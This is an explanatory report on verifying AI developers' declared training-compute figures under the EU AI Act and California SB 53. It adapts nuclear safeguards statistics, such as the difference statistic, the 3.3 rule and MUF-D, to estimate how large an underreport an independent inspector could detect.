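# Checking declared AI training compute against independent measurements

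## What a declared training-compute figure is and why it needs checking

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The European Union and California attach legal duties to models whose training compute exceeds a set amount, but authorities in both places depend on the figure that the developer calculates. Nuclear inspectors also start with a declaration, in which a plant operator states how much uranium or plutonium the plant holds, but they then measure some of the items themselves and compare the results. A similar check on training compute would need a measurement that does not come from the developer.

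### Operations, parameters and training

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or very small values. The EU's AI Act has a slightly wider definition, "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. FLOP is a count of operations, while chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second. Multiplying that speed by time gives a count.

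A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. In the forward pass, the chips run text through the model in fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

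Developers usually train the model further after this main phase (pre-training), for instance to make it follow instructions or reason through problems. This extra phase used to be small. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that one such step for Meta's Llama 3 405B model used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For the reasoning model R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, they estimate that the later phase used roughly 20% of the total. A declaration that covers only pre-training can therefore omit a substantial part of the compute.

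### Why laws use training compute, and where they set the line

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Erben and colleagues point to data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tend to predict text better, and they regard compute as the best proxy available before a model's release. A developer can estimate it before training starts. Larger runs also cost more, so a compute threshold mainly affects well-funded companies. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP. An outsider could also, in principle, check how much hardware a developer used without seeing the model's design.

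The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, since smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that the legal thresholds lack a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues accept part of this criticism and recommend raising the EU threshold tenfold so that it captures only the most advanced models. This dispute is about where to set the threshold, but a developer's declared figure can be wrong at any threshold and would still need checking.

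Under the text of the EU AI Act in force on 27 July 2026, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative computation to train counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider (the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market) shows otherwise. The Act classes models with these capabilities as general-purpose models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can put a model below the threshold into the same class on other grounds. Commission guidance also gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, which helps to determine whether a model is general-purpose at all.

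California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", ten times the EU's main threshold. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The compute total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report for each new model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California State Assembly says the bill targets developers of "the most powerful and expensive models".

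Both thresholds rely on self-reporting. In the EU, the provider notifies the Commission and supplies the supporting evidence. It may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30% to estimate its compute. The Commission can demand documents, and its power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026. But Erben and colleagues warn that comparing a provider's documents with one another would not expose a fraudulent report, because all the information comes from the provider. They think direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

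California requires even less disclosure. The transparency report must state such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the list in AGORA's copy of the law contains no compute figure. A developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations and need not publish the number. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider, among other aims, allowing parties other than the developer to verify who falls under those definitions.

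### Two formulas

A developer can calculate training compute from the chips or from the model. The European Commission (2025) sets out both approaches in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the number of operations that count towards training as a share of what the chips could do at peak speed. Chips never reach that peak, because they have to wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish.

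The guidelines apply this formula to an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips (one chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour). That is 200,000 × 3,600 = 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the chips could have performed 2.16 × 10^23 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 10^23.

The chip-hours in this example come from the model's published description, but the 50% is an assumption. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. If that range holds here, the training compute could be anywhere from 4.3 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so uncertainty in this one factor produces a threefold range.

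The architecture-based formula needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula 6 × P × D estimates training compute, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses roughly 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses about twice as many, which brings the total to 6. For a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the European Commission calculates 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

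The formula is an approximation, though often a close one. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues cite. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for any one token, so for them P should include only the active parameters.

D also needs care, because it counts every token the chips process, including repeats. One model in the European Commission's examples has 2.6 billion parameters and a data set of 61 billion tokens, but its developer ran the data through the model 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. The correct result is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone who used the size of the data set as D would get 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 164, even though the parameter count and data set size are both accurate.

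### Operations that count and operations that do not

The chips in a training run execute more operations than the declared figure includes. The largest routine difference comes from recomputing activations, the intermediate results that the chips produce in the forward pass and need again in the backward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the chips discard some and recalculate them later. The European Commission's guidelines do not require providers to count this recomputation.

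If the chips recompute every activation, they in effect perform the forward pass twice, so they execute 8 operations per parameter and token instead of the 6 in the formula above. In a run correctly declared at 10^25 FLOP, they would then execute about 1.33 × 10^25. Other work outside the count, such as tests of the half-trained model, widens the gap. As a round illustration, suppose that a developer correctly declares a run at 10^25 FLOP, but the hardware operations, meaning everything the chips executed, total 1.5 × 10^25.

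Repeated work also occupies the chips and consumes electricity, so measurements taken from outside the chips include it. An inspector who estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations from such evidence and compared this directly with the declaration would accuse an honest developer of leaving out a third of the run. But if the inspector accepts without proof that a third of the operations were repeats, a developer can pass off real training as recomputation.

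Utilisation figures can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the chips used for a training run could have performed 3.33 × 10^25 operations at peak speed in the time available. Their utilisation might be 30% based only on the operations that belong in the training-compute figure, but 45% based on all the operations they executed. Both percentages are correct, but only the 30% gives the right answer in the hardware-based formula.

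SB 53's definition mentions neither recomputation nor hardware operations. A run with 0.8 × 10^26 counted operations and 1.2 × 10^26 hardware operations could therefore fall above or below California's threshold, depending on how one reads the law.

### Underreports and undeclared runs

A developer can evade a compute threshold by declaring a run but understating its size (an underreport) or by not declaring the run at all (an undeclared run). Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems, which require different evidence.

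When a developer underreports a training run, the authority already knows that the run took place, who carried it out and what figure the developer gave. It has to measure the same run in another way and see whether the results agree. The larger the run, the larger the share of its compute the developer would have to leave out to bring the figure down to the EU threshold. That share is about 17% for a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 80% for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a fairly crude measurement might reveal the larger omission.

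An undeclared run has no declared figure to check, so the authority must first find the run. Erben and colleagues discuss ways to do this, including requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers, keeping a register of big computing clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors locate the chips, check a record of what each data centre did with them, and establish that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

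The main subject here is underreports rather than undeclared runs, because a comparison needs a declared value. The two problems can overlap. A developer could carry out part of a declared run in a data centre that the inspector does not know about and leave that part out of the declared figure. Measurements at the known site would then match the declaration, even though it was an underreport.

### Errors, false alarms and detection

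Two honest measurements of the same thing rarely agree exactly, so a difference alone does not prove that a declaration is false. Suppose a farmer owes a toll on every kilogram of grain and declares the weight of 100 sacks, about 50 kg each, using the farm's own scale. A toll collector then weighs the same sacks on a second scale.

Some of the disagreement is random error, which varies independently from one weighing to the next. If its typical size (its standard deviation) is 0.5 kg on each scale, it will typically move the two totals for 100 sacks apart by only about 7 kg, because readings that are too high partly cancel readings that are too low. The rest is systematic error, which all the weighings share. If the calibration of the two scales differs by 0.5 kg, the gap is in the same direction for every sack and adds up to 50 kg over the whole load. More weighings on the same two scales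 do not reduce this gap, so the collector needs a better calibration or a different kind of scale.

The collector also has to decide how large a shortfall justifies an accusation. The false-alarm probability is the chance of accusing an honest farmer. The detection probability is the chance of catching a farmer who has understated the load by a given amount. Suppose the collector knows that calibration differences are typically about 0.5 kg per sack, but doesn't know their direction this time, and that the errors follow a bell curve. To keep the false-alarm probability at 5%, the collector must then ignore any shortfall below about 83 kg. A farmer who hides exactly 83 kg still escapes half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the measured shortfall as to increase it. The detection floor is the amount a farmer must hide for the detection probability to reach 95%, which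 here is about 166 kg, or 3.3% of the load.

A stricter collector could accuse farmers at a discrepancy of 50 kg. This would lower the detection floor to about 133 kg, but roughly one honest farmer in six would be accused. Weighing 1,000 sacks instead of 100 would leave the floor at 3.3% of the load, because nearly all of the remaining error is systematic. If all the error were random, weighing 100 sacks would lower the floor to about 0.5%.

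Much of the error in an estimate of training compute is probably systematic too. A wrong value for utilisation or peak chip speed skews the compute estimated for every chip-hour in the same direction, and counting the chip-hours more carefully doesn't correct it. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with both random and systematic errors for decades. They combine the differences between their own values and the operator's into a single number, called the difference statistic.

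## How nuclear inspectors test an operator's figures against their own

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use their declared nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Each plant's operator keeps accounts of how much uranium or plutonium has arrived, left and remained. But an operator who secretly removed plutonium could also alter the accounts to hide the loss. IAEA inspectors therefore measure some of the material themselves and test whether their results differ from the operator's figures by more than measurement error can explain.

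### Paired measurements

The operator declares a value for every item, such as the mass of plutonium in each container. The inspectors sort similar items into groups called strata, pick a random sample from each stratum and measure the items in it. This gives them a pair of values for each sampled item, the operator's and their own. The sample has to be random because an operator who could predict which items would be measured could falsify only the others.

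Operators and inspectors usually measure in different ways. Operators often have a laboratory analyse a small amount of the material, while inspectors often bring a portable detector that records gamma rays or neutrons from the whole item. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017) explain in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* that measuring with the detector is harder because conditions at the plant vary and the items may differ from those used to calibrate it. The inspector's value is therefore usually less accurate than the operator's. The comparison can still work, but the inspectors have to know how large both parties' errors tend to be.

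### Testing one item at a time

The simplest test looks at each pair separately. If O is the operator's value and I is the inspector's, the relative difference is:

d = (O − I) / O

An operator who has removed material and wants to hide it will declare more than is there, which makes d, the difference between the operator's figure and the inspector's, positive. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger et al., 2016) describes a test that raises an alarm when d exceeds about three standard deviations. The standard deviation is the typical size of d when the operator is honest, and it includes both the operator's and the inspector's errors.

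Burr and colleagues simulate a stratum of 200 nearly equal items, which can be pictured as containers with 1 kg of plutonium each. The random error is 1% for the operator and 5% for the inspector, and the systematic errors are 0.1% and 0.5%. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the standard deviation of d is √(0.01² + 0.05² + 0.001² + 0.005²), or about 5.1%. The alarm threshold of three standard deviations is therefore about 15%, so a container declared at 1 kg sets off an alarm only if the inspector measures less than roughly 850 g.

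This high threshold protects honest operators by keeping the chance of a false alarm to about 0.13% for one item and about 3% for a sample of 22. But it also makes small falsifications hard to detect. Suppose an operator takes 40 g from every container, 8 kg in total, and still declares 1 kg for each. By a calculation from the same settings, testing 22 containers individually would catch this only about a quarter of the time.

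### The difference statistic

A small gap that recurs in every pair is easier to see in the average. Inspectors therefore also calculate the difference statistic:

D = N × mean of (O − I)

The mean is over the n items in the sample, and N is the number of items in the whole stratum, so D is an estimate of how much the operator has overstated the stratum's total. If the operator's values exceed the inspector's by 40 g on average and the stratum has 200 items, D is 200 × 0.04 kg = 8 kg.

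Even with an honest operator, D will rarely be exactly zero. To work out how far it can stray, Burr and colleagues use the same error model for both parties:

O = μ × (1 + S_O + R_O)

I = μ × (1 + S_I + R_I)

Here μ is the unknown true amount in the item, R is the random error and S is the systematic error. S is the same for all items in one inspection but changes between inspections, mainly because the party recalibrates its instruments. Both errors follow a bell curve centered on zero.

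When the inspector subtracts I from O, the true amount cancels and only the errors remain. The random errors of the two parties combine into δ_R² = 0.01² + 0.05² = 0.0026, and the systematic errors into δ_S² = 0.001² + 0.005² = 0.000026. For items of equal size, the standard deviation of D as a fraction of the total amount T is then:

σ_D / T = √(δ_R² / n + δ_S²)

Increasing the sample size n shrinks only the random part, because the systematic part does not depend on n.

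Real items vary in size, and Burr and colleagues give a longer formula for that case:

σ_D² = (N/n) × δ_R² × Σμ² + T² × δ_S² + ((N − n)/n) × N × σ_μ² × δ_S²

The first two terms match the simple version, where Σμ² is the sum of the squared true amounts. The last term depends on σ_μ, the spread of the true amounts. It accounts for the chance that the sample contains too many large or small items, and it is zero when the inspector measures every item. In the simulated stratum the items differ by only about 1%, so this term is negligible.

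### The 3.3 rule

The inspectors still have to choose an alarm threshold. If the operator is honest, D exceeds 1.65 standard deviations about 5% of the time, so a threshold there gives a 5% probability of a false alarm. If the operator has overstated the stratum by 3.3 standard deviations, D varies around 3.3, and measurement error pulls it below 1.65 only 5% of the time. The smallest overstatement the test detects with 95% probability, called the detection floor, is therefore 3.3 × σ_D. Bonner and colleagues give the same explanation for the closely related test of a plant's material balance.

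The table below applies this rule to the settings of Burr and colleagues. The percentages are calculated here from their formula.

| Items in the sample | Random part | Standard deviation of D | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.14% | 1.25% | 4.1% |
| 50 | 0.72% | 0.88% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.51% | 0.72% | 2.4% |
| 200 (all items) | 0.36% | 0.62% | 2.1% |
| Systematic error alone | 0 | 0.51% | 1.7% |

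Measuring 200 items instead of 20 takes ten times the work but only halves the detection floor. Even an inspector who measured all 200 items repeatedly with the same calibration could not get the floor below 1.7%. Better calibration would help more, because nearly all of the systematic error in this example comes from the inspector's detector. Halving that error from 0.5% to 0.25% would reduce the 1.7% to about 0.9%.

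Whether a floor of 4% is good enough depends on how much material is involved. For plutonium, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg, which it calls a significant quantity because it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive from that much. That is 4% of a 200 kg stratum. To meet the goal, the standard deviation of D must be no more than 8/3.3, or 2.42 kg. Burr and colleagues find that a sample of 22 items is enough, and the formula gives the same answer, with a standard deviation of 2.45 kg for 21 items and 2.40 kg for 22. So an inspector could meet the goal by measuring about one container in nine. If the goal were 3 kg, no sample would be large enough, because systematic error alone puts the floor at 3.4 kg.

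Inspectors may also want fewer false alarms than one in 20. Burr and colleagues describe a stricter version in which D has to exceed three standard deviations, which would happen with an honest operator only about once in 740 tests. This raises the detection floor from 3.3 to about 4.65 standard deviations, or from 4.1% to 5.8% of the total for a sample of 20.

### Many small falsifications or a few large ones

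D works best against an operator who falsifies every item by a small amount. In its technical manual on statistical methods, the IAEA (1982) cites a proof that, if an operator falsifies all items in a stratum by the same amount, no other statistic has a better chance of detecting it. In the earlier example, where the operator takes 40 g from each of 200 containers, D would detect the loss about 95% of the time with a sample of 22, while the one-item tests would detect it about a quarter of the time. The false-alarm probabilities differ slightly (5% and 3%), but that explains little of the gap.

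The result changes if the operator empties eight containers completely and leaves the other 192 alone. The loss is again 8 kg. A one-item test will detect an empty container, but only if that container is in the sample, and a random sample of 22 includes at least one of the eight only 61% of the time. The inspector would need to sample 62 containers to raise this to 95%.

D does hardly any better in this case. Each empty container in the sample adds about 9 kg to D, which is normally enough for an alarm. But if the sample contains none of them, D looks just as it would for an honest operator. The detection probability is about 63%, not the 95% given by the 3.3 rule. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that falsification can itself widen the spread of D and distort its bell curve, so that detection probabilities based on honest data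 can be "far too optimistic".

The two tests therefore complement each other. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, the IAEA's sampling plans assume one-item tests, even though D is better at detecting small, widespread biases. The study examines whether inspectors who use both tests could take smaller samples and still reach the required detection probability.

### Where the error figures come from

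Every threshold so far has assumed that the sizes of the random and systematic errors are known, but in practice inspectors have to estimate them. One way is to list the possible sources of error in a measurement and add up their effects, but this tends to leave some out. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the example of a gamma-ray method for measuring uranium. Calculations of this kind put its random error at about 1% or less, while comparisons on actual drums of uranium oxide gave 2% to 4%. An inspector who relied on the calculation would set the alarm threshold far too low and accuse honest operators.

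The other way is to use paired measurements from earlier inspections. Each party usually measures an item only once, so if an inspector's readings on ten drums vary, the detector could be imprecise or the drums could really contain different amounts. In 1948, the statistician F. Grubbs published a method for separating these two sources of variation.

Grubbs' estimator makes use of the fact that both parties measured the same drums. If one drum contains more uranium than another, both values tend to be higher for it, whereas the parties' random errors have nothing to do with each other. The covariance of the two sets of values, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is therefore an estimate of the real variation between drums. Subtracting it leaves the random error:

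inspector's random-error variance = variance of I − covariance of O and I

Suppose the inspector's values have a variance of 13 kg², the operator's have a variance of 9.25 kg², and the covariance is 9 kg². Subtracting the covariance from each variance gives a random-error variance of 4 kg² for the inspector and 0.25 kg² for the operator, or standard deviations of 2 kg and 0.5 kg.

Systematic error doesn't appear in this calculation, because within one inspection it moves all of a party's values in the same direction. Inspectors can detect it by comparing several inspections. If the operator's values averaged 1% above the inspector's last year and 0.5% below them this year, inspectors attribute part of that change to random error and the rest to systematic error.

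### Why a few past inspections are not enough

Estimates based on few data can go badly wrong. Burr and colleagues give real measurements from three inspections of four uranium oxide drums each. In two of the three, the inspector's values tended to fall as the operator's rose. Grubbs' method then estimates a negative variance for the true amounts, though a variance can't be negative. With only four drums, random errors had hidden the real differences between them.

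The number of inspections matters more than the number of drums when estimating systematic error. All the pairs in an inspection share the same systematic error, so even 100 pairs provide only one example of it. Bonner and colleagues simulated five past inspections with ten pairs each. The estimates of the operator's random error had a relative standard deviation of 8% to 37%, depending on the shape of the error distribution, and the estimates of the operator's systematic error had one of about 50%. With two inspections of five pairs each, even the random-error estimate was uncertain by about 50%.

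Burr and colleagues simulated inspection planning when the inspectors had to work out the sample size from error estimates based on past data. The correct sample size for detecting 8 kg was 22 items. With two past inspections of two pairs each, the inspectors' answer was typically off by 13 items. Larger sets of past data reduced this to between six and eight items. Even five inspections with 100 pairs each, which Burr and colleagues call unrealistically many, left an error of about six.

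A wrong estimate also changes the false-alarm probability. Suppose an inspector measures all 200 items in the example and sets the threshold for a 5% false-alarm probability, but the true systematic error is one and a half times the estimate. The actual probability would then be about 11%.

The method also assumes that the operator reported past data honestly. Bonner and colleagues say that inspectors should apply Grubbs' estimator only to pairs that show no evidence of falsification. If an operator had falsified figures by varying amounts over several years, the systematic error would look larger than it is, and inspectors who used those data would set their threshold too high. Bonner and colleagues propose adding outside knowledge to the estimate, for instance that the operator's measurements are probably more precise than the inspector's. This can make up for some of the missing data if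 that knowledge is correct.

### Material unaccounted for

So far the operator has removed material and declared it as still present. An operator could also remove material and then declare the remaining amount correctly. The inspector's measurements would agree with the declaration, and D would be close to zero. But the plant's accounts would no longer add up. The gap is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

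MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

If nobody steals material from a plant, its MUF differs from zero only because of measurement errors, recording mistakes and ordinary losses, such as material that sticks to equipment. A thief who wants to keep MUF near zero has to falsify at least one of the four figures, and inspectors can use D to look for that falsification.

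The IAEA's manual illustrates this with a plant that starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800. It should have 700 left, but the operator has secretly removed 100, so only 600 remain. For simplicity, the example leaves out measurement error and assumes that the inspector measures everything.

| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true ending inventory of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
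| An ending inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments overstated by 20 and ending inventory by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |

D is negative in two of these cases because the formula for MUF subtracts shipments and ending inventory, so the differences for those strata are subtracted too. The operator can move the missing 100 units between MUF and D, but MUF − D is 100 in every case because D measures how far the operator's figures in the balance differ from the inspector's. Subtracting D from MUF replaces the operator's figures with the inspector's, which is why the IAEA treats MUF − D as the inspector's own estimate of MUF.

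Inspectors can use these quantities in two ways. *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)*, a conference paper from the early 1980s, describes a two-step procedure in which inspectors first test D and, if they find no significant difference, accept the operator's data and test the operator's MUF. The alternative is a single test of MUF − D. In its manual, the IAEA prefers the single test because it has the higher detection probability. An operator who splits a loss between MUF and falsified records might keep each part small enough to pass its own test, but MUF − D would still contain the whole loss.

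Subtracting D also largely cancels the operator's measurement errors, because they affect both MUF and D. For an example plant that makes uranium fuel, the manual gives a variance of 45,010 kg² for MUF and 85,993 kg² for D. If the two were independent, their variances would add, giving MUF − D a standard deviation of about 362 kg. Because of the cancellation, the variance of MUF − D is only 40,983 kg², which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 202 kg. This is slightly less than the 212 kg for MUF alone.

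Errors that both parties make do not cancel in this way. If the operator and the inspector draw their samples by the same flawed method, for instance, both values are wrong by the same amount, so the error does not show up in D and remains in MUF − D. According to the manual, D shows only the difference between the two parties. Reading it as the operator's error assumes that the inspector's measurements are free of bias. An independent measurement is valuable because it does not share the operator's errors, and the same would be true of a check on training compute.

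None of these tests covers material that the inspectors never see. According to the manual, "material not made available for inspection is clearly not safeguarded". For example, a container that an operator hides before the inspection begins appears in neither the accounts nor the sample.

### When 8 kg is a tiny share of the total

The measurement errors above are percentages, but the IAEA's goal for plutonium is a fixed 8 kg. The same percentage error amounts to more plutonium at a larger plant. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year, which is 800 kg of plutonium. If the standard deviation of its material balance is 0.5% of that amount, or 4 kg, the detection floor is 3.3 × 4, or about 13 kg. A test with a 5% false-alarm probability would catch a loss of 8 kg over the year only about 64% of the time.

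For a detection floor of 8 kg, the plant would have to reduce its error to 0.3%. Bonner and colleagues say that large plants try to keep the error as small as they reasonably can but cannot reach the 8 kg goal. The other option is to calculate the balance more often. The plant handles about 67 kg in one month, and 0.5% of this is 0.33 kg, so the balance would almost certainly reveal a theft of 8 kg within that month.

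Monthly balances help much less against a slow thief. Someone who took 8 kg in equal parts over a year would remove only 0.67 kg a month. If the error is mainly systematic, it is the same percentage of the total each month, so averaging the monthly results does not remove it. Bonner and colleagues cite work from the 1980s on a patient thief's best strategy, which found that one annual test would be more likely than monthly tests to detect such a loss.

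The problem is greater at the largest plants. According to Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), the reprocessing plant then nearing completion at Rokkasho in northern Japan could produce as much as 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A loss of 8 kg would be 0.1% of that, and a test could detect it reliably only if the error in the annual balance were no more than about 0.03%. If the error were 0.5%, as in the earlier example, the smallest loss a test could reliably detect would be about 132 kg, or more than 16 significant quantities. Greenpeace, which was campaigning against the plant, claimed that IAEA methods would miss the removal of tens of kilograms a year.

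Besides accounting, inspectors at such plants can use cameras and radiation detectors to watch for material leaving by an unexpected route. These may well deter a thief, but Bonner and colleagues note that their detection probability is hard to quantify.

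## Applying the paired test to a training run

To apply this test to training compute, an authority would have to decide what takes the place of a container of plutonium and who supplies the second measurement. Nobody appears to have published a version of the difference statistic for compute. In the closest study, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes.

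Krawec discusses three of these tools at length and expects the ones that need no inspector's measurement to transfer soonest. The accountancy tool is based on the physical inventory listing that a nuclear plant must submit. The listing itemises all the plant's nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and the IAEA uses it to work out the plant's material balance. Krawec's equivalent is a confidential hardware inventory report, in which a developer or data-centre operator lists every chip, server, memory unit and cooling system at a site. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because it would need a central body with the power to demand such reports. Voluntary disclosures by developers, including summaries of their compute usage, get a medium rating. A public database of news, patents and shipping records gets a high rating because independent researchers could build it without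 anyone's permission.

A hardware inventory is also more like a list of a plant's centrifuges than a list of its uranium. An inspector can use it to work out how much a site could have computed (the capacity balance), but it doesn't show how much compute a particular run used.

### From containers to server-hours

No published work seems to apply the paired test to a training run, so the table below is original. The item can be a whole run or something much smaller, such as one server working for one hour.

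| Part of the nuclear test | If the item is a whole run | If the item is one server for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's value | The declared training compute | The operations that the developer's records assign to that server and hour |
| Inspector's value | A separate estimate for the run, for instance from its energy use | A meter reading for that server, or a rerun of its work |
| Stratum | Similar runs on similar chips | All hours of all servers of one type at the site |
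| Sample | Often the only run there is | Server-hours picked at random |
| Past pairs that supply the error variances | Earlier runs with a declared and a measured value | Server-hours from earlier inspections |

A training run contains many server-hours for the inspector to sample. For example, a developer that trains a model on 1,000 servers for 60 days uses 1.44 million server-hours. If each server has eight chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, one server-hour is about 1.15 × 10^19 FLOP and the whole run is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

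A larger sample reduces only random error. Suppose the two parties' combined random error is 20% for a single server-hour and their combined systematic error is 10%. By the formula for the difference statistic, a sample of 400 server-hours cuts the random error to 1%, but the total error is still slightly over 10%. Measuring all 1.44 million server-hours would still leave it at about 10%.

The inspector's stratum also has to include everything the servers did, because a developer could record some of the training hours as customer service, meaning hours in which the servers ran finished models for users. If the inspector sampled only the hours that the developer assigned to the training run, every pair would match and the inspector would miss the mislabeled hours.

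### Computation cannot go back on the scale

Unlike a container of plutonium, a training run can't be measured again if an inspector doubts the first reading. Once finished, it leaves behind a trained model, log files, an electricity bill, and perhaps copies of the model saved during training, and the developer produces most of these records. The inspector therefore has to measure the run while it is under way, rely on the records it leaves, or repeat part of the computation.

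An inspector also has far fewer training runs to compare than the 200 containers of nearly equal size in the nuclear example. A developer may carry out only a few runs near a legal threshold in a year, each with different chips, software or model design. With only one whole run to check, the distinction between random and systematic error stops mattering, because the inspector cannot average either away.

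A developer would also cheat in the opposite direction from a nuclear operator. An operator who has removed plutonium overstates what remains, so inspectors look for declared values that are too high. A developer who wants to stay below a threshold understates what the run used, so inspectors have to look at the opposite tail of the distribution, where declared values are too low. The measurement errors that harm honest parties therefore differ as well. An honest operator can come under suspicion when a detector reads low, and an honest developer when the compute estimate is too high.

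The other tail still deserves some attention, because a developer with a second, secret run on the same chips could overstate the declared run's compute to account for the chips' extra use.

### The test for a single run

For one run, the natural statistic is the logarithm of the ratio between the two values:

d = ln(I / O)

O is the declared compute and I is the inspector's value. The difference d is zero if they agree and positive if the inspector finds more compute than the developer declared. For small gaps, d is almost the same as the percentage difference. For example, a 5% gap gives a d of 0.049.

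The logarithm matters when errors are large, as they are likely to be for compute. Estimates of training compute are products of several factors, so their errors multiply, and taking the logarithm lets us add them instead. Overestimates and underestimates by the same factor also give errors of equal size. An estimate that is twice the true value gives +0.69 and one that is half of it gives −0.69, whereas the percentage errors would be +100% and −50%.

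The variance of d for an honest developer is the sum of the two parties' relative error variances:

σ_d² = σ_O² + σ_I²

Here σ_O and σ_I include both random and systematic error. As in the nuclear test, an alarm at d > 1.65 × σ_d gives a false-alarm probability of 5%, if the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale.

Suppose the developer's figure has a relative error of 10% and the inspector's has one of 20%. Then σ_d is √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22, and the alarm threshold is 0.37. The inspector's value would have to exceed the declared value by about 45% to trigger the alarm. For a run declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, any measurement up to about 1.3 × 10^25 would pass. A developer would have to use roughly twice the declared compute to be caught 95% of the time.

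Both values must refer to the same quantity. An inspector who directly compared the honest run's declared 10^25 FLOP with its 1.5 × 10^25 hardware operations would get d = ln(1.5), or 0.41, which is above the threshold.

### Why the two values must be independent

The test needs two values that share no source of error and no supplier of data. If they have an error in common, the formula for the variance needs a further term:

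σ_d² = σ_O² + σ_I² − 2 × cov(O, I)

The covariance is between the two relative errors. If both parties use the same wrong figure for the chips' peak speed, the mistake multiplies both values by the same factor and cancels in the ratio. So d stays near zero even though both values are wrong, just as a shared sampling flaw stays hidden in the nuclear test.

A developer that supplies data for both values can introduce the same error, of whatever size it chooses, into each. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the 6 × P × D formula this takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer reports only 4 trillion tokens and so declares 9.6 × 10^24. The inspector counts the chips and hours independently but takes the utilisation figure from the developer, whose software calculates it from the number of tokens. True utilisation was 40%, but the software calculates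 16% from the false token count, so the inspector also arrives at 9.6 × 10^24 and d is zero.

An inspector who had measured utilisation separately would have found 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and a d of 0.92. A careful inspector might also have noticed that 16% utilisation is below the usual range for language models, but a developer with less compute to hide could stay within that range.

Krawec recommends that AI verification adopt the IAEA's practice of comparing separate streams of information. For AI, these would be open sources, voluntary disclosures, and third-party measurements or inspections. These streams must also be independent of one another, since a news article that repeats a developer's press release provides no additional evidence.

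### Where the error variances would come from

The inspector also needs values for σ_O and σ_I. The IAEA can estimate them from the pairs it collected at earlier inspections, but there appears to be no public archive of such pairs for frontier training runs, the largest and most advanced ones. Such an archive probably can't exist yet. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), authorities have no technical means of checking a developer's claims about a run, so there are no inspector's values to pair with the declared ones.

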